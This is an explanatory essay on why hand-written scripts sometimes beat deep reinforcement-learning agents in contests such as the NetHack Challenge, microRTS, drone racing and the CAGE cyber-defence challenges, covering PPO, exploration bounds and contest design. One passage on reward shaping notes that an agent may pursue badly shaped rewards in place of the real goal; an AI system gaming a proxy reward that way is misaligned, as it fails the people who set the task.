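# Why hand-written heuristics sometimes beat learned agents in competitions

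## Scripts, learned agents and how a contest compares them

Many computer programs make a series of decisions to play games, fly drones, route vehicles or defend networks. A script, or heuristic, is a program whose behaviour a person writes by hand, as rules, a state machine or a scoring formula. A learned agent develops its behaviour from experience, through a training procedure that a person sets up. The usual procedure is deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

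Some competitions give scripts and learned agents the same task and rank them by one score. The results are mixed, even though learning from self-play alone had already produced programs with top world performance in chess and Go when Geffner (2018) surveyed the field in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*. Scripts won the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest in a very hard dungeon game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best script reached nearly three times the median score of the best entry with a neural network. A learned agent won the Abu Dhabi drone race of April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small neural network flew the winning drone, which beat every rival AI team and three human world champions. Scripts also won most of the early competitions in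 microRTS, a small real-time strategy game. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes the first deep RL agent to win that competition, in 2023.

### A robot with a battery

A parcel-delivery robot is a common example in AI teaching. *Prototypical Applications*, a page of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes one that carries parcels and drinks between laboratories and offices. Suppose such a robot must also manage its battery, and that it makes one decision a minute.

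The *state* is everything about the building that matters at that minute, such as the battery level, the robot's position, the parcels waiting and whether another robot occupies the charger. The *observation* is the part of the state that the robot learns from its sensors and messages. It may leave out the charger if that is around a corner. The *action* is what the robot does next: fetch, deliver, charge or wait. The robot receives a numerical *reward* after each action. In this example, the reward is 1 for each parcel delivered and −20 for a flat battery in a corridor, since somebody then has to carry the robot home. One working day is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. A day with 40 deliveries and no breakdown has a return of 40, while a day with 45 deliveries and one breakdown has a return of 25.

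A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot has observed to its next action, and the task is to find one with a high average return. The problem is sequential because a decision can look good when the robot makes it and turn out badly later. For example, fetching one more parcel at 22% battery earns a reward within minutes but may lead to a penalty several decisions later.

Here is a script for the job:

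```
if battery < 20%: go to the charger and plug in
else if plugged in and battery < 80%: keep charging
else if carrying a parcel: take it to its address
else if a parcel is waiting: fetch the nearest one
else: wait beside the charger
```

The script would work on the first morning. Its five lines encode the knowledge that a flat battery is a disaster, that 20% charge is enough to reach the charger from anywhere in the building, and that near parcels are better than far ones. Facts about which actions are legal, useful or safe are called domain constraints, and the author has included these without the robot ever having broken down.

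A script's knowledge is only as accurate as its author's assumptions about the building. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot similar to the parcel robot but simpler. It can search for empty cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge, and it needs rescuing if it runs out of power during a search. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* computes the best policy for this robot. With the basic settings, the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, which is roughly what a sensible person would write. But changing one transition probability to 0.9 makes searching the best action in both states. A script that recharges at low battery would then earn less return than it could every day, and nothing in the script would correct this.

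### How PPO would learn the same job

A learner starts with far less built-in knowledge than a script. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a learner that is initially given only the sets of possible states and actions. It has to find out by acting how its actions change the world and which outcomes bring reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one widely used way of doing this, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. For the parcel robot it would go as follows. A neural network takes in the observation and puts out a probability for each action. At the start these probabilities are close to arbitrary, so the simulated robot wanders, charges when it is full and breaks down often. The program runs many simulated robots for a stretch of time and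 records each observation, action and reward. A second network learns to predict the return from any given situation; write its prediction as $V$. For every recorded decision the program then estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better things went than predicted:

$$A_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $s_t$ the state at that step, $T$ the end of the recorded stretch, and $\gamma$ a number at or just below 1 that, when below 1, gives distant rewards slightly less weight. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

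The difficulty is how far to move. The advantages are noisy estimates from one batch of experience, and a large step on a noisy estimate can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore looks at the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of the action taken, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

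with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose that at 25% battery the network gives "charge" a probability of 0.10, and that in one simulated day the robot happens to charge there and does better than predicted. The update pushes the probability up, but beyond 0.12 the formula offers no further gain. To go higher, the program has to collect new experience with the changed policy and find the same thing again. The limit matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues tried the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the average was 0.82; with no limit at all it was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up much worse than random.

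After enough simulated days, the robot would probably learn something like the script's first line, although no line of code would contain it. It might also learn a better rule, because a network can combine the battery level, the hour and the parcel queue. The robot could then charge at 40% on a quiet morning but wait until 15% in the afternoon rush. The appeal of learning is this flexibility, which a five-line script lacks.

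*Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer, 2025) compares scripts with learned agents in a simulation of a real paper-products warehouse with 40 robots and three charging stations. The simplest scripts sent a robot to charge when its battery fell to 20% and released it at a fixed upper level. The best plain script used two upper levels, 40% when orders were queuing and 100% otherwise, and finished an order in 702 seconds on average. The best PPO agent, after at most four million training steps on four weeks of orders, needed 589 seconds on weeks it had not seen. But a PPO agent whose training reward was the service time itself, which the researchers wanted to reduce, needed 4,898 seconds. The researchers then added a rule that calls robots back from the charger if orders are waiting and no robot is free. With this rule, the best script needed 628 seconds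 and the best learned agent 582, which cut the learned agent's lead from 113 seconds to 46.

### From pure script to pure learning

The learned agents in that warehouse all followed a hand-written rule. An action mask, a filter that removes some actions from the learner's choice, forced them to charge at 20% battery or below, as the first line of the script did. Mixtures like this are common, so it helps to place contest entries on a scale from fully scripted to fully learned.

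| Kind of entry | What a person supplies | What the computer works out | Parcel robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every rule and every number | Nothing in advance | The five lines above |
| Rules with tuned parameters | The form of the rules | The numbers | A program tries many pairs of thresholds in place of 20% and 80% and keeps the best |
| Search or optimisation with a known model | A model of the task and a goal | Each action, at the moment of choice | The robot simulates the next hour for each option and takes the best |
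| Hybrid agent | Some of the decisions, or a solver for them | The remaining decisions, by training | A rule forces charging at 20%; a network decides the rest |
| Pure deep RL | Observations, actions, reward and training procedure | The whole policy | A network makes every choice |

The methods in the second and last rows are more alike than they look. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (Powell, 2019) divides all methods for making policies into policy search and lookahead. Policy search means choosing a family of functions and looking for the member that performs best, while lookahead means approximating how a decision now will affect the future. Tuning two thresholds and training with PPO are both policy search, but the first adjusts two numbers and the second adjusts thousands or millions. Tuned rules also have a long history outside AI. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation*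 (2022) traces the order-up-to rule for inventory, which refills stock to a set level, back to at least 1960.

Planners and solvers, in the middle row, differ from scripts, though people often count them as scripts. Geffner treats hand-written programs, learners and solvers as three different things. A learner derives a function from data or experience. A solver takes a description of a problem and computes the answer to that one case, without training and without an author deciding the answer beforehand. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) points out that a solver needs knowledge of the environment, since it cannot predict the effects of its actions without a model. So when a planner beats a learned agent, it probably does so because it has an accurate model and enough computing time, whereas a script probably wins because somebody wrote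 tactical knowledge into it.

Contest reports often group hand-written heuristics with other non-neural methods. The "symbolic" track of the NetHack Challenge was open to any agent without a neural network. In microRTS, entrants may use a simulator of the game to try out plans, according to IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition*. *microPhantom* (2020) describes the bot that won the partially observable track in 2018 and 2019. It contained a constraint solver, so calling it a "hand-written heuristic" would be only partly accurate at best.

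Agents labelled as learned can also contain hand-written parts. The top "neural" entry in NetHack was a hybrid in which hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a trained network handled only the fighting. Bahnam and colleagues' drone used a trained network for control, but it estimated its position by combining another network's gate detections with an engineer's model of how the drone moves.

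No point on the scale is best in every case. Powell divides his two strategies into four classes of policy. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) cites a 2016 study by Powell and Meisel in which each of the four could perform best on a single energy-storage problem, depending on the data.

### What a fair comparison needs

Contest organisers choose the number used to rank entries. In the drone race it was the time for two laps. In microRTS it is points from a round robin, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw, according to the organisers' MicroRTS AI Competition page. The NetHack organisers ranked entries by completed games and broke ties by median in-game score. No entry came close to completing the game, so the median score decided the ranking. The reward an entrant uses in training may differ from the contest score. Bahnam and colleagues, for instance, trained their controllers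 with a penalty for crashing, although the race was scored only on time.

A contest score can only be used to compare scripts with learning if the entries are otherwise on equal terms, most obviously in the information they receive. The drone race organisers helped equalise information by supplying identical drones with a single camera and banning motion tracking and precise measurement of the track. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a planning-based entry that reached the podium in several categories under these restrictions. Contests can easily do worse. In CAGE Challenge 4, a cyber-defence contest, the documented observation omits whether an agent is still busy with its last action, but *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports that both standard learned defenders get this information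 another way.

Entrants given the same actions can still face problems of different difficulty. Every NetHack entrant had the same 113 keys. The winning team, AutoAscend, wrapped them in code so that its combat routine chose among 34 meaningful moves, such as a ranged attack to the left. Kakao Brain, the team behind a fully neural entry, also regrouped the keys into types of action, directions and items. The rules allowed both, but a learner that has to press raw keys is solving a harder problem than a script that issues whole moves, so a poor result for that learner would be weak evidence against learning.

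Time limits on each move tend to favour scripts. A few if-statements run almost instantly, whereas a large network, or a search through possible futures, may not finish in time. The microRTS limit of 100 milliseconds per step, without a graphics processor, seriously constrained Goodfriend's agent. The NetHack organisers removed most of this handicap by giving every submission the same type of machine, with a graphics processor.

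That equalised computation during the test but not beforehand, which organisers cannot easily police. Kakao Brain trained each of its policies for 10 billion steps on 16 data-centre graphics processors. A baseline that another team shared with all entrants needed less than a day on one consumer card, and scored far lower than the leaders. For the symbolic teams, the comparable input was human labour. They started from nothing and often wrote many thousands of lines of code, while the neural teams could start from two working baselines. A contest with a closing date compares what people managed to build by then. With another year, or a hundred times the hardware, the same people might have finished in a different order.

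Research papers outside contests have a worse version of this problem, because the same people usually build the learned agent and choose the scripts it has to beat. *A Prescriptive Dirichlet Power Allocation Policy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a learned controller for a group of four batteries with four simple fixed-weight rules, and warns that "this is not a fair comparison". In an open contest, someone who wants the script to win has written it, which is a good reason to give contests more weight than the baseline results in a paper.

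Finally, a gap between two scores is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of an identical CAGE 4 policy could differ by up to 14.9 points. First and second place on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart, so their order could reverse on a second run. The NetHack organisers played 4,096 games for each final submission, and a threefold difference in the median over that many games is not due to chance.

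## Four explanations and a test that separates them

A script can beat a learned agent for four reasons. The script may contain knowledge that the learner had to discover. The learner may have maximised the wrong reward, or it may have had too little experience. The contest's scoring, budgets or opponents may also have favoured scripts. Anyone who wants a better agent needs to know which of these happened, because more training fixes a lack of experience but can make an agent with the wrong reward worse.

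### Knowledge the learner has to discover

A member of the team that won the NetHack Challenge, posting on Reddit as procedural_only, explained the result. NetHack draws its dungeon in text characters. A programmer who sees one of these characters next to the player knows that it stands for an object, that the player can kick it, and roughly what happens if someone throws it. A network has to learn all this from patterns of characters. Programmers also know what a weapon is and what people do with potions, and they can read the game's wiki. The team member added that current learning algorithms struggle with such a game anyway, because the player sees only part of the dungeon, most points come from killing monsters, and games are long.

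Another Reddit user, moschles, put the argument more bluntly in the same thread, saying that a hand-coded bot will always beat one that learns from scratch because the programmer has already done the thinking. A third, timthebaker, replied that AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, had learned chess from nothing but the rules and outplayed every traditional chess program. Hand-written rules have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. For example, a rule against giving up a piece for a less valuable one would forbid many good sacrifices. moschles answered that AlphaZero had needed about 2,000 specialised chips and over a million dollars, and that a team with such resources would win at NetHack too.

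With that answer, the explanation is no longer about knowledge alone. If a bigger training budget would reverse the result, then enough experience can substitute for the script's knowledge. The thread is mostly opinion, but procedural_only had some direct evidence. The winning team had also tried MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of a game and plans with it, on a simplified set of actions, and could not improve its score.

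If knowledge is the main cause, a learner that receives the script's constraints, for instance as an action mask, should catch up without extra training. Scripts should also do best in tasks with many arbitrary rules, and lose their lead when the rules change in ways the scripts' programmers did not foresee.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known argument for experience is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook with the can-collecting robot. It describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first but later stops helping or gets in the way. A method that relies on massive computation then overtakes it, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In 1997 a chess program based on deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to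 encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern some 20 years later, with programs that used search and self-play. In speech recognition, the two approaches met in a competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, where statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". He says the extra computation arrives over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and a contest is usually over by then. So he would expect scripts to win some contests, and only a long run of such wins could count against his view. This makes the experience explanation hard to refute, because its supporters can answer every defeat by asking for a larger training budget. They can make it testable by predicting that the learner's score should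 still be rising when training stops and that the gap between learner and script should shrink as the budget grows. Sutton's argument also favours search as much as learning, so a planner beating a trained network is not evidence against it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* that learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labelling images. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and learning this too would take orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network, the training procedure and the labels. Brooks therefore wanted to count everything a solution requires, including all the human effort. He also warned that trained networks would draw too much power for many small robots, a worry that looks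 weaker now that a small network has flown the winning drone in Abu Dhabi. His main point still holds for contests, because even in the purest deep RL entry a person chooses the observations, actions and reward, and these choices can decide whether it learns anything.

Other critics question how far the examples generalise. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that in chess and Go a program can generate its own data by playing, choose which situations to learn about, and get information of uniform quality. Few practical tasks are like this. Rice and colleagues note that nobody can train a network defender against live intrusions on a production network, so learners practise in simulators. A simulator can produce as many attacks as needed, but a person decided how the attackers behave, and more training in the simulator will not correct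 that person's mistakes.

*Epistemic Compression* (2026) proposes an "Efficient Lesson" to replace the "Bitter Lesson" in settings where data are scarce and conditions keep shifting. On this view, simple methods with domain knowledge do better there because experts filter out accidental patterns that a learner would pick up. This is a good objection to deploying a learned agent in a changing world, but it has less force in contests where agents are trained and tested in the same simulator.

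In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutton why a learner should not start from human knowledge and continue from there. Sutton answered that nothing makes this bad in principle, but that in practice it had always turned out badly. He speculated that this was because people get locked into the knowledge approach. That may be right about research careers, but in some tasks a little knowledge at the start saves a learner an enormous amount of time.

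### A lock with ten choices

Suppose a lock needs ten correct choices in a row. At each step the agent picks one of four actions, and exactly one is right. It makes all ten choices before it finds out whether the lock has opened, and only an open lock earns a reward. The probability that random choices open it is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

so a random agent succeeds once in 1,048,576 tries on average. It could easily be unlucky, and for a 95% chance of at least one success it needs about 3.1 million tries. A script that contains the sequence needs no practice at all and opens the lock at once.

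Partial knowledge also helps, because each correct choice that a person supplies divides the expected number of tries by four. A learner given five of the ten choices needs 1,024 tries on average. An action mask that removes two wrong actions at every step has the same effect, because $2^{10}$ is also 1,024. Knowledge therefore substitutes for samples, and the knowledge and experience explanations overlap. If the script beats a learner at this lock, one observer can say that the script contained the sequence and another that the learner was a million tries short, and both are right. They disagree only about whether collecting the missing experience would take less effort than writing down the missing knowledge.

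PPO would have great trouble with this lock. As long as every try fails, every reward is zero and the second network learns to predict zero, so the advantages vanish and the update has nothing to reinforce. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a similar task, in which one action in four leads a step forward and the other three a step back. When the path is long, an agent exploring at random practically never reaches the reward, so estimates of the policy's gradient are zero there too. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the lock back at least to Koenig and Simmons, explains that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, fails in the same way because it changes none of its estimates until it happens on the right sequence.

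However, the million tries result from blind exploration, and a learner that explores more cleverly may not need them. Suppose a light comes on after each correct choice. A learner that remembers which action turned on which light can work through the lock one step at a time. It makes at most three wrong guesses per step, or 30 in all, so it opens the lock by the 31st try. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains more generally that an algorithm that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all the choices at once. Algorithms that do adapt must track what they are still uncertain about, which is hard with a neural network and camera images.

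*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) addresses that difficulty by using an existing policy, which may be a script, as a guide. Applied to the lock, the guide makes the first nine choices and the learner makes only the last, which it finds in four random tries on average. Then the guide makes eight choices and the learner makes two, the second of which it already knows, and so on until the learner makes all ten. Learning the whole sequence takes about 40 tries. The paper proves that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task under a common form of blind exploration, but grows only polynomially with a suitable guide. The guide may often choose badly, as long as it reaches the situations that the best policy passes through.

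### A lower bound on experience

The lock is a special case, but there is also a general result about how much experience a learner needs. Take a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The task is *tabular*, which means that the learner can list the states and treats each one separately. It knows nothing about the effects of its actions. After some number of episodes $\tau$ it must name a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and it must be right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that for every learner that can do this there is a task on which

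$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{3456}\,\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The theorem requires $H \ge 4$, $\varepsilon \le H/24$, $\delta \le 1/16$, and episodes that are long enough compared with the number of states. It allows the effect of an action to depend on the step.

The hard tasks in the proof work like a long row of slot machines. The agent decides when to leave a waiting state, walks through a tree of states to one of its end points and takes an action there. It then lands in a rewarding state with probability one half, except that one combination of moment, end point and action makes this probability slightly higher. To notice an advantage worth $\varepsilon$ in return, which is a difference in probability of roughly $\varepsilon/H$, the learner has to try each combination about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ times. There are on the order of $HSA$ combinations, so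 the bound is on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ tries.

For a task with 344 states, four actions and episodes of 100 steps, the bound is about 1.2 million episodes, or 119 million decisions, to find a policy within 1 point of the best, out of a possible 100, with 95% confidence. This is a small task, whose states could be listed on a few sheets of paper. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of episodes, and better algorithms cannot reduce this number much in the worst case. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithm that matches the bound up to a constant factor, and only in some regimes.

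Still, the formula does not predict how long PPO will need on a particular game. It describes the hardest task of a given size, and most tasks are easier. It leaves out generalisation, which is the main reason to use a neural network. A network applies what it has learned in one state to similar ones, whereas a tabular learner must learn each state separately. The formula also assumes that the learner sees the full state, which is false in NetHack. It leaves out prior knowledge too, so it does not apply to a script or to a learner that starts with some of the facts written into the script.

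The formula can also be far too optimistic, because it holds for the best possible learner. With its lights, the ten-step lock has only about a dozen states, so the bound is at most a few hundred episodes, while blind guessing needs a million. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) offers a measure closer to practice, the effective horizon. This is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best action if it judges everything beyond them by random play. It predicts deep RL performance fairly well, but it too ignores generalisation, and computing it requires a complete table of the task.

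### Wrong rewards and contest rules

The learned agent may lose because its training reward differs from the contest score. Sutton said in the interview with Patel that in reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever earns reward. If that reward differs from the contest score, even a perfect learner will learn the wrong task, while a programmer can write a script directly for the contest rules. This explanation predicts that the learned agent will beat the script when both are scored by the agent's training reward, and that longer training will leave the agent's contest score unchanged or lower it.

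A reward can also be correct but hard to learn from. The lock's reward is an example, because the agent gets it only for opening the lock and has nothing to guide it before then. In the NetHack thread, a user called gor-ren recommended *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards that lead the agent towards the goal. Such a reward for each light would let PPO learn to open the lock quickly. But somebody has to know that the lights matter, so reward shaping is another way to give the learner knowledge. Badly shaped rewards can also create a reward problem, if the agent pursues them instead of the goal.

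A script could win because of the contest's design, even if the learned agent's training had gone well. Time limits and closing dates can favour scripts, and so can a fixed opponent, because a programmer can study it and write a response to each of its habits. A fixed opponent may also help learned agents, since they can practise against it indefinitely. Rice and colleagues make the most detailed case for looking at the contest first, and in their example the rules hurt the script. The CAGE 4 simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a computer, even if it discards the order because the agent is busy. A hand-written rule picked the right computers more often than KEEP, a learned defender, but scored 333 points lower, almost entirely because of these deductions. When the researchers held each order back until the agent was free, they could no longer tell the two scores apart. If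 contest design is the cause, changes like this should alter the ranking without anyone retraining or rewriting an agent.

### Comparing the agents on both numbers

We can settle much of this by measuring both agents on contest score and training reward. Let $J$ be a policy's contest score and $R$ its expected training reward. Suppose the script $h$ has beaten the trained agent $p$, so $J(h) > J(p)$. The test is to run the script, add up the training reward it would have collected, and compare that with the trained agent's.

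If $R(h) > R(p)$, training failed to find a policy that earns more reward, so a wrong reward cannot be the whole cause. In the warehouse study by Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer, the PPO agent trained on service time itself was about seven times slower than the best plain script. $R$ and $J$ were the same in that case, so the learning was at fault.

If $R(p) \ge R(h)$ while $J(h) > J(p)$, the reward is wrong, because it ranks the trained agent at least as high as the script while the contest ranks the script higher. The policy with the highest reward might still be the best one in the contest, in which case further training would eventually help, but a team that sees this result should check the reward before buying more computing time.

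The comparison is valid only if both numbers come from the same conditions. If the learner collects more reward than the script on the training maps but less on the contest maps, the change of maps is the likely cause.

The size of each problem is a separate matter. Let $\pi_R$ be the best policy for the training reward, among all policies that the contest allows. Then

$$J(h) - J(p) = \big[J(h) - J(\pi_R)\big] + \big[J(\pi_R) - J(p)\big]$$

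The first bracket is the damage the reward would do even if learning were perfect. If the reward equals the contest score, no policy beats $\pi_R$, so this bracket is zero or negative and the script's whole lead comes from the second bracket. The second bracket covers everything that stops the trained agent from matching $\pi_R$, such as too little experience, poor exploration, missing observations or a network that is too small.

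The parcel robot can illustrate the brackets. Suppose a contest scores parcels and flat batteries as before, but the training reward omits the penalty of 20. Suppose also that the best policy for this reward risks a flat battery to deliver a few more parcels.

| Policy | Parcels | Flat batteries | $R$ | $J$ | First bracket | Second bracket | Script's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script $h$ | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | | | |
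| Best policy for the reward, $\pi_R$ | 45 | 1 | 45 | 25 | | | |
| Well-trained agent | 43 | 1 | 43 | 23 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Half-trained agent | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 | −5 | 10 |

The well-trained agent collects more reward than the script but loses the contest, so the test correctly identifies the reward as the problem. The half-trained agent collects less reward than the script, so the test correctly shows that it has failed at its own objective. But its second bracket is negative. It scores better than $\pi_R$ because it has not yet learned to run the battery flat, and more training would lower its score from 30 points towards 25. A team that ran only the test might conclude that the agent needed more experience, so the size of the first bracket matters too.

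The second bracket also mixes problems that need different remedies. Let $\pi_N$ be the best policy for the reward that the learner's own network can represent with the observations it receives. Then

$$J(\pi_R) - J(p) = \big[J(\pi_R) - J(\pi_N)\big] + \big[J(\pi_N) - J(p)\big]$$

The first term covers the limits of the agent's observations and network. If the script can tell whether the charger is occupied and the parcel robot can't, no amount of practice will make up for it. The last term is what better or longer training could remove, and Sutton's prediction is about this term. Knowledge can also reduce it, as the lock showed, so the formula does not separate the knowledge explanation from the experience explanation. A team can separate them only by giving the learner more knowledge and more experience in turn, then comparing the resources each requires.

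Nobody can compute $\pi_R$ or $\pi_N$ in a game like NetHack, so people have to estimate the brackets from experiments. The simplest experiment is to keep training and record $R$ and $J$. If both rise, the learner probably lacked experience. If $R$ rises while $J$ falls, the problem is the reward. Contest design needs a separate experiment because the formula takes $J$ as given. The organisers have to keep both policies fixed, change the scoring rule, the time limit or the opponents, and see whether the script still wins.

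## Cyber defence: rules at the top of CAGE Challenge 4

The CAGE Challenges are public contests in which programs defend a simulated computer network against an intruder. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, runs them on a simulator called CybORG. Learned agents won the second contest, in 2022. In the fourth, in 2024, a rule that fits in three lines took third place, and the best entry that relied on learning came fifth.

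A team called Mindrake won the first contest, which ended in February 2022 according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page, using hierarchical PPO. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) says the team trained one PPO policy against each of two scripted attackers, then trained a third policy to choose between those two policies. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an average loss of only 8.09 points over 100 steps against the more damaging attacker, in a game where the defender loses 10 points for a single step with the main server compromised.

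### CAGE 2: learned agents against a careless rule

The second contest kept much the same network, with 13 machines in three subnets, but gave the defender far more actions. At each step it chose one of 145, such as analysing a machine, setting up a decoy service, removing malicious software or restoring a machine to a clean state. One attacker, B-line, knew the network and went straight for the operational server. Another, Meander, explored one subnet at a time, and a third, Sleep, did nothing. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the reward at each step as

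$$R_t = -0.1\,(h_t - 1) - s_t - r_t - 10\,i_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of ordinary machines that the attacker fully controls and $s_t$ the number of servers. $r_t$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $i_t$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from $h_t$ because the attacker always holds one machine that the defender cannot clean. The organisers played 1,000 games for each attacker at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps) and added up the nine averages. Entrants could therefore train their agents on the same score that decided the ranking.

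The organisers' PPO baseline scored −95.47, and their scripted baseline, which only restores machines, scored −823.89. The winning team, CardiffUni, scored −54.57 with hierarchical PPO, and learned agents took the next four places, all within three points of that score.

The scripted baseline was poor, so its heavy defeat is weak evidence against scripts in general. Its published scores against the two active attackers add up to −658, so it must have lost the other 165 points against the attacker that does nothing. Those games last 180 steps in total, and only restoring machines loses points in them. The baseline therefore spent about nine steps in ten restoring healthy machines. Wolk and colleagues explain that it looks only at the latest observation and that the simulated users produce many false alarms.

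Nobody entered a better script. Kiely and colleagues found only one submission of the 18 without a deep neural network, a tree search that scored lowest and was too slow to finish more than two games per condition. The winner was partly scripted. Kiely and colleagues label it hierarchical PPO plus a heuristic, and *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) explains that a hand-written rule decided which of its trained policies to use. CAGE 2 is good evidence that PPO can learn this task, but it does not show how PPO compares with a script that someone has worked to improve.

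The fixed attackers also suited learning, since entrants could train against the same opponents they would face. King, Bowman and Huang later slowed the attackers by making them skip about half their turns. The winner's losses rose by as much as 1,982%, even though slower attackers should have made defence easier. Its rule misclassified the slowed Meander as B-line and selected the wrong policy.

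In CAGE 3, which ended in February 2023, the defenders protected a network of drones from malware. *Canaries and Whistles* (2023) describes a hand-written agent that did better than earlier learned ones. The researchers then improved the learners' observations, removed noise from their reward, and gradually replaced their scripted teammates with learned ones during training. This narrowed the gap considerably, and a team that mixed scripted and learned drones set a new best score. The changes address missing information, hard exploration and a poor reward, so all three problems probably contributed to the script's lead.

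### Five defenders on a network that changes

CAGE 4 opened in February 2024 with a much harder task. Five defenders protect a network that supports a military base and its drones. Four each guard one security zone, and the fifth guards all three headquarters zones. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, redrawn at random for each episode, so defenders cannot memorise the layout. Defenders can send each other only 8-bit messages.

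Analysing a machine or setting up a decoy takes two time steps, removing malware takes three and restoring a machine takes five. A defender cannot cancel an action, and TTCP tells entrants to wait until it has finished before ordering another.

All rewards are penalties, so the best possible score is 0. The defenders lose points when simulated users cannot work, when users cannot reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalty for failed local work in an operational zone is normally 1 point, but it rises to 10 while that zone's mission is active. Restoring a machine removes an intruder but makes the machine unavailable to its user for five steps, so restoring a healthy machine during its zone's mission risks large penalties. Users also raise false alarms and occasionally let an attacker in by opening a phishing email.

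The attacker is also a fairly simple script. It picks a machine and chooses its next action at random, with fixed probabilities that depend on how much control it already has there. For example, once it fully controls a machine and has scanned the subnet, it disrupts the machine half the time and degrades its services the other half. Even a perfect defence of the five guarded areas would not end the attack, because the attacker always keeps a foothold in a contractor's network that nobody defends.

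The organisers ran each entry for 100 episodes of 500 steps against this attacker and ranked entries by average total reward. Rice and colleagues later measured a baseline of −6,592.68 for a team that does nothing.

| Place | Entry | Type | Score | Share of the do-nothing loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Winner | Probably a script | −113.81 | 98.3% |
| 2 | Runner-up | Probably a script | −118.46 | 98.2% |
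| 3 | PUNCH Cyber, version 1 | Script | −142.72 | 97.8% |
| 4 | PUNCH Cyber, version 2 | Script | −167.25 | 97.5% |
| 5 | KEEP | Graph-network PPO | −193.68 | 97.1% |
| Would have been 11 | PUNCH Cyber's PPO agent | PPO | −1,113.10 | 83.1% |

The leaderboard had 14 entries. The evidence that the top two were scripts is indirect. King and colleagues, who built KEEP, call it the highest-performing non-heuristic agent in the competition, which implies that all four entries above it were heuristics. They had an interest in describing it that way, but they were well placed to know, because all three co-wrote the organisers' account of the contest, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025), with members of other teams.

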